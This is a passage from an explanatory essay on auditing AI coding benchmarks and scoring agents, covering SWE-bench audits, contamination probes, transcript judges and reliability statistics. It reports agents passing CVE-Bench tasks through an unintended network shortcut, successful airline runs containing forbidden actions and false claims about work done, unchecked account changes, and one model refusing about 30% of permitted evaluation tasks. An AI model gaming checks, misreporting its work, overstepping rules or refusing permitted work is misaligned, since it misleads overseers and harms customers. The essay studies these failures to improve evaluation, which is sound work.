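- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the original fix that other correct solutions needn't share. One issue asked pylint, a program that checks Python code, to make use of type hints (notes in code about what kind of data it expects). The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
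- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. The programmers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults at once. The agent received the description of only one, but the tests checked all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample. A test that rejects correct work makes a task look hard, so tasks with such tests were especially likely to be audited. Mislabelled pictures are similarly overrepresented among the ImageNet photographs that every classifier gets wrong. The 59% rate therefore applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks that the audit found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

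That figure is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Few of those are likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently. But some could have tests that accept incomplete work, which the audit would have missed because it selected tasks from o3's failures.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

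### What the models remembered

One likely explanation was contamination, because AI companies train their models on public code that includes the projects in SWE-bench. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the later version would have had to guess the name.

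To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

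All three models reproduced details they could only have known from training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to both lines when given only the ID of the Django username task. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word. GPT-5.2 received an excerpt from an issue about a missing username and produced the original fix, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt had not mentioned.

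These examples prove that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many or how much this raised its score. Memory is especially useful when a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, because the model can supply the name without guessing. A model that remembers more can therefore outscore one that is better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of probe had found fewer and milder cases.

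### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and draws on private as well as public projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

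OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked a coding benchmark for broken tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the tasks, their tests and models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

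The faults were of four main kinds. Some tests were too strict about how the agent did the work, some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some prompts pointed to the wrong behaviour. These three can cause correct work to fail. The fourth kind, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete work pass.

The best model must have passed many of the broken tasks. It failed 144 tasks, or 19.7% of the benchmark. If about 219 tasks are broken, it passed about 75 of them, a tenth of the benchmark, even if every task it failed was broken. That minimum is 56 using the agents' count of broken tasks and 105 using the engineers'.

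Tests that check too little explain only some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, the model passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault. The model may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or memorized the original fix, or the engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks to be broken.

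Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults. The engineers also saw no unflagged tasks mixed in with the flagged ones, so we can't tell how often they would call an ordinary task broken. OpenAI also has an interest in how its models look on tests, and it announced the audit around the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol. One outside check appears in a LessWrong discussion titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, where a user describes auditing the entire set and judging 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that require particular names. If we leave out the tasks whose main fault is a test that checks too little, OpenAI's two reviews give 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

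We can't tell from the audit what the best model's score should have been. Overly strict tests may have rejected some of its correct solutions and lax ones accepted some wrong ones, so the only way to find out is to repair or remove the broken tasks and run the model again.

### Validating an end-state scorer

Testers usually check a scorer first with a reference solution. For every task in their benchmark, Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a known solution could reach the required state from a fresh environment. This rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't show whether a test rejects other correct solutions. For example, the original pylint fix passes the test that requires the name `get_annotation` because the programmers who wrote the fix also chose that name. Testers also need a solution from somebody who hasn't seen the reference solution.

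Do-nothing agents check for the opposite error. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a version of this in ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't read. Its makers kept a test only if the real program passed it and a dummy program failed it. A dummy exposes only the laxest tests, since most faulty work does at least something. The airline can go further and script several runs whose correct verdict it already knows:

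| Scripted run | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the scorer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 240 euros and marks the booking as refunded | Pass | The answer key is wrong |
| Pays 200 euros of fare and 40 euros of tax | Pass | The scorer accepts only one form of a correct refund |
| Does nothing | Fail | The scorer doesn't require any change |
| Pays 240 euros twice | Fail | The scorer looks for a payment without adding up the total |
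| Pays correctly but cancels another passenger's seat | Fail | The scorer ignores records outside the task |

Keren and colleagues generate tasks automatically and use an agent to check that each one can be solved. The agent receives the tool calls from the answer key in shuffled order with some details removed, and has to get the missing information from the simulated customer. Its success is evidence that the customer's instructions contain enough information, but weaker evidence that the key is correct. If a key wrongly included a 150-dollar certificate, the tool calls given to the agent would include it too, and the agent might issue it and pass.

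Expert review can catch mistakes in the answer key, but it misses some. Three engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the later audit still found 82 flawed tasks. The later reviewers had a better idea of where to look because o3 had repeatedly failed certain tasks. Anthropic recommends reading the transcripts of failed trials to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the scorer rejected a valid solution.

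Unusually consistent success deserves the same attention. In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack, in which they had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server directly through the test network. After the researchers closed this route, success rates fell by 10 percentage points.

A test can also stop working after its makers have validated it. OSWorld's browser tasks relied on live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's measured score by 28 points. The airline avoids this problem by testing on a frozen copy of its booking system, as long as it also freezes the date. Otherwise, a flight that was a week away when somebody wrote the task would soon be in the past.

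AI agents now make large audits much cheaper because they can read every test and run it against many attempted solutions. But in the SWE-bench Pro audit, agents found fewer faults than engineers did, and the difference was largest for tests that check too little. Agents named this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the percentage engineers reported. The airline could use agents for a first pass over its refund tasks, but employees should look for incomplete refunds that the scorer accepts.

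Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit trail. That trail would include the audit's results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see how much of a model's score depends on doubtful tasks. The second score will be less precise because it covers fewer tasks. On Princeton's 26 clean airline tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 11 points on all 50.

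## Scoring an agent by the steps it took

An end-state scorer can't distinguish good practice from luck. Suppose the refund agent finds the booking and pays 240 euros to the passenger's card without checking who wrote the email. The records match the answer key, so the run passes, but the agent would have made the same payment if a stranger had sent the email. In another run, the passenger mistypes her booking number, and the agent takes a sound route that nobody planned for: it finds her booking by flight and surname, checks her identity and pays.

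A scorer that uses the transcript can tell these runs apart, but if it is too strict about which steps the agent takes, it will fail the careful agent as well as the careless one.

### Required calls and reference sequences

The simplest method is a program that searches the transcript for particular tool calls, such as the identity check in Anthropic's refund example. It costs almost nothing to run and catches a skipped check. A list of forbidden calls, like those in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, catches prohibited actions that leave the database unchanged. But an agent that runs the identity check, gets the result "no match" and issues the refund anyway has still made the required call, so the program has to check the result as well. It will also wrongly fail an agent that confirms the passenger's identity with a tool the tester forgot to list.

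A stricter program compares the whole run with a reference sequence: find the booking, read the fare rules, check identity, pay, write to the passenger. An exact comparison catches every missing, extra or misplaced step. However, the first three steps can be done in six equally good orders, and the comparison accepts only one. It also fails an agent that looks up the booking again to make sure the payment arrived. If the tester requires only that all five steps appear, in any order, an agent can pay before checking identity and still pass.

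It is better to specify only the order that matters, which here is identity before payment. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract such rules from the agent's own instructions. AgentPex also predicts the sequence of calls a request should need. In one run, an agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings, and AgentPex marked it down for not looking them up again afterwards. The extra lookup is a sensible precaution, since a cancellation can fail silently. But an agent can depart from a predicted plan, as it can from any reference sequence, and still do the job properly.

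### Rubrics for agents

A program can't easily determine whether the agent explained the fare rules correctly or ignored something the passenger told it. For that, testers give an LLM judge the transcript and a rubric. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, classifies agent rubrics along four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. The airline could apply them to two of its criteria like this:

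| Axis | "Checks identity before paying" | "States the refund deadline correctly" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation surface | Tool calls in the transcript | Message to the passenger |
| Verification mechanism | Program | LLM judge |
| Scoring semantics | A violation fails the trial | An error costs points |
| Criterion origin | The airline's security policy | Customer-service staff |

The way criteria are combined into a score can change the result considerably. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, each criterion covers either correctness or safety, and an agent has to meet all of them to pass. Good work therefore can't make up for a dangerous step, but a single mistake by the judge can fail a perfect run. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect run with ten criteria fails 18% of the time. Anthropic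 instead recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay them is better than one that fails immediately. The airline can combine the two methods by giving points for most criteria and automatically failing any run that misses one of a few critical ones.

Some of *ShellBench*'s criteria concern the agent's sources. The request asks which files the agent used, and the judge checks that the answer names them. An agent could name a file it never opened, so a tester who wants to confirm the sources should compare the answer with the transcript.

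Who writes the criteria also matters. In *LH-Bench*, a benchmark of long office tasks, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with one another more when experts wrote the rubric (a kappa of 0.60) than when a language model did (0.46). Judges can agree and still be wrong, but at least one must be wrong when they disagree.

### What pass rates concealed in 6,390 transcripts

Human readers can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. They may also mistake an unfamiliar route for an error, and they can read only a small share of the transcripts. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts, someone who reads 20 of them has only a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

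The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines transcripts from the institute's tests of agents based on nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025. The tests covered 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each, and an agent proved it had solved a task by submitting a hidden piece of text. Staff read a sample of failed attempts on ten tasks, noted anything odd and then used automated searches of the transcripts to find out how common it was.

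One model, labelled B4, refused in about 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts had around 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered the refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted all these attempts as failures, although B4 had never tried to solve the task. If an agent refuses 30% of attempts and solves half of the rest, its pass rate is 35%, and a tester who sees only that number will underestimate what the agent can do.

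Another model's transcripts contained a usage-policy warning from its developer 31% of the time. Three models tended to give up on hard tasks, declaring them impossible or asking the user for help. Two others produced very little reasoning although the testers had set reasoning to "high", so their scores may not reflect the setup the testers intended.

The refusal figures are reliable because they come from searches for exact phrases. The evidence on giving up is less reliable, since some of it comes from a language model that labelled single messages from some of the transcripts, and the institute did not check those labels against human ones.

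### Successes that broke the rules

In its guide, Anthropic warns against checking that an agent followed particular steps in a particular order. Its engineers found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test designers didn't expect. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue for evaluating the process, since a good outcome can hide skipped steps and invented tool use. The UIUC Kang Lab, which publishes the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, recommends measuring both outcome and process.

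The case for looking at the process depends on how often agents succeed improperly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted such cases for three models on τ-bench, with four trials per task. GPT-5 acted as the judge. It received the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript, and checked each run for six kinds of violation:

- taking an action that the policy forbids
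- misstating the policy
- claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done, or the reverse
- misreporting data such as prices or flight times
- ignoring what the customer wanted
- leaving a direct question unanswered

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation:

| Model | Airline: all successes | Airline: no violation | Retail: all successes | Retail: no violation |
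|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Mistral beats Kimi on the retail tasks if we count all successes, and loses to it if we count only the clean ones.

These figures include more than forbidden actions, which made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in successful airline runs, depending on the model. More than half of the violations were false statements to the customer about the policy, the flight or what the agent had done. An airline should care about those too, because a passenger who is told the wrong deadline will plan around it. But checking the agent's messages could catch many of them without any rule about the steps it took.

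GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and a model acting as judge can favour its own work. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in about 94–95% of them. They give no figure for the violations it missed. If GPT-5 missed more of its own violations than of the other models', its lead is smaller than the table suggests.

Sharma and colleagues found an even higher rate with AgentPex, but many of the violations were minor. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule or departed from the predicted plan. By far the most common violation in that model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited but a customer would be unlikely to notice.

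A different model, o4-mini, had the best average score for following workflow rules among the three models tested. But it was also the only one that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. So the agent with the best average score can still be the most dangerous. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may break fewer rules.

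### Which steps belong in the score

In its guide, Anthropic generally prefers to grade results, but its refund example also requires a call to the identity-checking tool, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. A step belongs in the score if the airline would object to skipping it even when the result was right. That includes checking a passenger's identity and getting her consent before cancelling her flight, but not the order in which the agent reads the booking and the fare rules.

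For some instructions, whether to score the step or only the result depends on why the step is required. In one τ²-bench run, an agent working for an airline was told to use a calculator tool but added $248 and $259 itself, and correctly got $507. If the airline requires the calculator only to get correct totals, it can score just the totals. If an auditor needs a record of every calculation, the calculator call is part of the task and should be scored too.

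Testers can sometimes turn a rule about steps into a test of results. The airline could add a task in which an impostor asks for the 240 euros to be sent to a different card. An agent that never checks identity will pay, and the payment will appear in the end state. That agent could still score 98% if only one of 50 tasks involves an impostor, so the airline should report results on impostor tasks separately. Testers still need the transcript to catch an agent that opens the wrong passenger's records but changes nothing.

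### Checking transcript judges against people

Human checks of transcript judges have mostly looked at the violations that the judges reported. Sharma and colleagues had people review 15 of AgentPex's assessments. Thirteen reported a violation, and all 13 were right. The other two found the run compliant. Such a sample gives some evidence of precision but almost none of recall. To measure recall, the airline's employees would have to read runs that the judge had passed and count the violations it missed.

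*CooperBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that work together, offers a more balanced check of an LLM judge. Researchers agreed on definitions of the ways cooperation fails, then adjusted the judge to apply them. The judge had to support each label with evidence. Human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs and matched the judge on 48, or 96%, with a plausible range of 86% to 99%. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

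A transcript judge is also a poor substitute for an end-state check. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for the agent's conduct in conversation to predict which runs would fail τ²-bench, and the AUC was only 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Some database mistakes are not visible in the conversation. AgentPex costs about two cents per transcript, so the airline can afford to run both it and an end-state check.

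### Finding the step where a run went wrong

To repair an agent, an engineer needs to know where a failed run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into success, provided the later steps adjusted to the correction. If a run has several, they choose the earliest.

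*DeFA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings wrongly at step 16 and reports the wrong count at step 19. The decisive error is the comparison at step 16, three steps before the wrong answer appears.

Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts find the decisive error in each run. The experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2%.

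Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, found the right step in 46.0% of runs from automatically designed systems and 29.1% of runs from a hand-built one. An engineer could use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but it still picks the wrong step in more than half of runs.

People don't always agree on which step a run failed at either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience all chose the same point of failure in 74% of runs, and at least two agreed in 96%. These figures suggest that 100% is not a realistic target, though they aren't a strict upper limit for *FALAT* because the study used different runs.

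*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who trace an agent's failure to its cause assume one decisive error, while in practice small errors may accumulate. For example, a refund agent might misread a date slightly, skip one lookup and phrase a question vaguely, and fail only because it did all three.

Researchers can avoid paying people to label errors by inserting errors into runs at known steps, but the insertion may leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a system in one such dataset whose recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A judge could score well on that system's runs by finding where the reasoning stops, without identifying the error itself.

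### When several agents share the work

Suppose the airline splits the refund job among three agents, one to check eligibility, one to make payments and one to write to passengers. The eligibility agent works out that the passenger should get 240 euros but passes on only the word "approved", so the payment agent guesses the amount. Each agent's steps look reasonable on their own, so a reviewer has to read the messages between the agents to find the mistake.

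Taxonomies give testers standard names for such failures. The best known, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), sorts 14 kinds of failure into three broad categories. *Repair or Resample?* reduced it to four common patterns, each linked to a type of repair. Even with so few categories, a shared guide and practice examples, the three annotators' agreement on the main category gave a kappa of only 0.62. Kinds of failure are evidently hard to tell apart, so small differences between two agents' failure counts may not mean much.

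*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories and 26 specific kinds of failure. A random sample of 50 runs contained all six categories and about 81% of the specific kinds, but finding 99% of them took 2,000 runs. The rarest kinds included misreading a tool's output and failing to share information. The airline could therefore learn the main ways its agents fail by reading 50 failed refunds, but it might miss cases where the payment agent guesses an amount.

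## Repeated runs and margins of error

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 140 of 200 tasks, or 70%. If an engineer repeats the test without changing the agent, the score might be 67% or 73%.

A classifier's score varies by chance only because of which emails are chosen for the test. A language model's score also varies because the model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent's score has both of these sources of variation, and its environment and any simulated user can also behave differently from run to run.

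Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model on the same Django task at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that scores vary most on complex tasks involving several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make. The Opus and Qwen models it tested had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen's result was not reproducible.

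### Variation between questions and within them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the chance variation in a score into two parts. Some questions are harder than others, so a test that happens to include many hard ones gives a lower score. This is the between-question variance, *B*. The model may also answer the same question correctly in one trial and wrongly in another, which is the within-question variance, *W*. With *n* independently drawn questions and *K* trials of each, the standard error (the typical size of the score's chance error) is

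standard error = √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose a language model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, with *B* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.06. To know how it would do on other questions of the same kind, we need both parts. If we care only about these 200 questions, we can drop *B*, because the questions will be the same next time.

| Standard error for | One trial per question | Five trials per question |
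|---|---|---|
| The wider population of similar questions | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| These 200 questions | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

Running 200 questions five times each more than halves the error for that fixed set but barely reduces it for the wider population of questions. Even unlimited trials would only bring the error for the wider population down to 2.7 points. Asking 400 different questions once each would reduce it to 2.3 points, with 400 attempts instead of 1,000.

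Treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 1.4 points, half the correct figure for the wider population of questions. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

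Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation within questions. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. *B* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. *W* disappears but *B* rises to 1/4, so the total stays the same and repeated trials can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. In one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

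### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The two rows of the table correspond to a distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). The report calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The airline needs benchmark accuracy to check whether a new prompt has broken any of 200 refund tasks that used to work. It needs generalized accuracy to predict how the agent will handle next month's requests.

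According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. We can then conclude that one model did better on this test, but not that it would do better on similar tests.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields. A simple model of this kind gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the chance *p* of a correct answer:

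ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

If a language model's ability is 1, it has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a bell curve and estimates them using every language model's answers. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. These margins depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, and testers can partly check those assumptions against the data.

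The method also provides information about the test itself. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, some of the models averaged about 83% on each of two kinds of task, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Repeated trials of the same question gave more consistent results for the table problems, but scores varied more from one table problem to another. More trials per question would therefore reduce the margin of error more for the logic task, while more questions would reduce it more for the table task.

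No statistical method can make the questions representative. The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that test makers drew the questions at random from a larger population, which they seldom do. If the airline's staff choose 200 memorable refund disputes, the margin of error applies to other memorable disputes, and the agent may do much better or worse on ordinary requests.

### Related questions and paired comparisons

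The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Suppose the airline's 200 tasks come from 50 cancelled flights, with four passengers from each. If the agent misreads the rules for a flight, it may fail all four. In the extreme case where the four always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the standard error for one trial doubles from 3.2 to 6.5 points.

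Statisticians call such groups clusters and adjust the standard error for how closely results within each group agree. When Miller made this adjustment for Anthropic models, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks can make the margin smaller. Suppose the airline tries two refund agents on its 200 tasks, once each, and the tasks are independent:

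| | New agent succeeds | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent succeeds | 124 | 4 |
| Old agent fails | 16 | 56 |

The new agent scores 70% and the old one 64%. If we treat these as two separate tests, the difference is 6 points with a margin of about 9, so it could easily be chance. But the agents had the same result on 180 tasks, so those tasks can't show which agent is better. On the other 20, the new agent won 16 times. A paired comparison, which calculates the difference task by task, gives 6 points with a margin of about 4, which is good evidence that the new agent is better.

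Pairing helps when two systems tend to fail the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends it whenever practical, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments it can detect differences several times smaller. The gain depends on which two systems are compared, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model generally can't show which differences are real, and readers need the results for each question.

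Testers can also calculate in advance how many runs they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 15.7 × *σ*²/*d*² runs of each agent, where *σ* is the standard deviation, in points, of scores between runs on a fixed set of tasks. The median *σ* in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, a 1-point improvement takes 36, and a 10-point improvement takes one. These runs all use the same 500 tasks, so an agent that does better on them may not do better on others.

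### At least one success or every success

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* trials succeed is pass^k = *p*^*k*. Testers calculate both for each task and then average each over the tasks.

They don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what would happen if they picked *k* of those trials at random. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

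pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials of a task, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the ten trials include at least one success.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer can run a coding agent three times and keep the version that works, if there is a way to tell which one does. An agent that handles airline refunds has to get each passenger's refund right the first time.

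An agent's average success rate doesn't determine how it will do on either measure. For example, two agents can both average 75% if Agent A succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 94% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 56% |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.0625 |
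| Variance within tasks | 0.1875 | 0.125 |

Agent A is better if one success in three is enough, and Agent B is better if all three must succeed. Each agent's variances add up to 0.1875, which is 0.75 × 0.25, as they do for any pass-or-fail test with a 75% average. With one trial per task, either agent succeeds on about 150 of 200 tasks, and the results don't show whether a failed task would fail again. Averaging a thousand runs would still give 75% for both. To tell the agents apart, the tester has to repeat each task and count the successes for each task separately.

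The airline can use those counts to identify the kinds of request that Agent B handles badly and send them to an employee. It can't do this for Agent A, which has no kind of request that it handles especially badly. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers make the same point about agents that fail on a fixed set of tasks, and recommend that testers report how much results vary on each task.

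A real agent's chance of success varies from task to task. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If its chance had been 34.4% on every task, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the model could solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, with a substantial group in between.

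### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k is one way to measure reliability, but it doesn't show whether an agent can cope with a reworded request or how much harm its failures do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | Measures | What the airline would want |
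|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | The same request gets the same result at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | The agent succeeds as often when the booking search times out or the passenger writes carelessly |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence shows which refunds an employee should check |
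| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | The agent rarely breaks a rule, and does little damage when it does |

Discrimination here is the AUC of the agent's confidence, and the Brier score is based on the average squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times, calculates (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and averages over the tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if half succeed. An agent that approves the same valid refund in three of five attempts scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for that task. Over many trials, Agent A would score 0.25 and Agent B 0.5.

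An agent that always fails a task also scores 1, because the formula is meant to separate consistency from ability. As a result, if a new model succeeds half the time on a task that its predecessor always failed, the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0, even though the new model is better. The score also depends on the number of trials. With only five, an agent whose results are coin flips would score 0.2 on average, because some sets of five come out lopsided by chance.

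The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement because a good average could hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% scores 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, this agent would lose only 0.0025 compared with one that never did any harm, and slightly steadier costs could make up the difference.

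The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 GAIA tasks, such as finding information on the web, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail.

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA their confidence scores were no better at distinguishing right answers from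 wrong ones.

The overall score probably understates progress somewhat. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so they had little room to improve. The consistency score also penalises an agent for changing the order of its steps, which often doesn't matter when handling a refund. These objections don't apply to outcome consistency, which was low for all the models. But a model can also lose points on that measure when it starts to solve harder tasks that it used to fail every time. This may be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Pass^k would help to settle the question, because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

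They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and an LLM judge assessed safety. Companies have also released stronger models since.

### Humanity's First Exam

Even the best current models score lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

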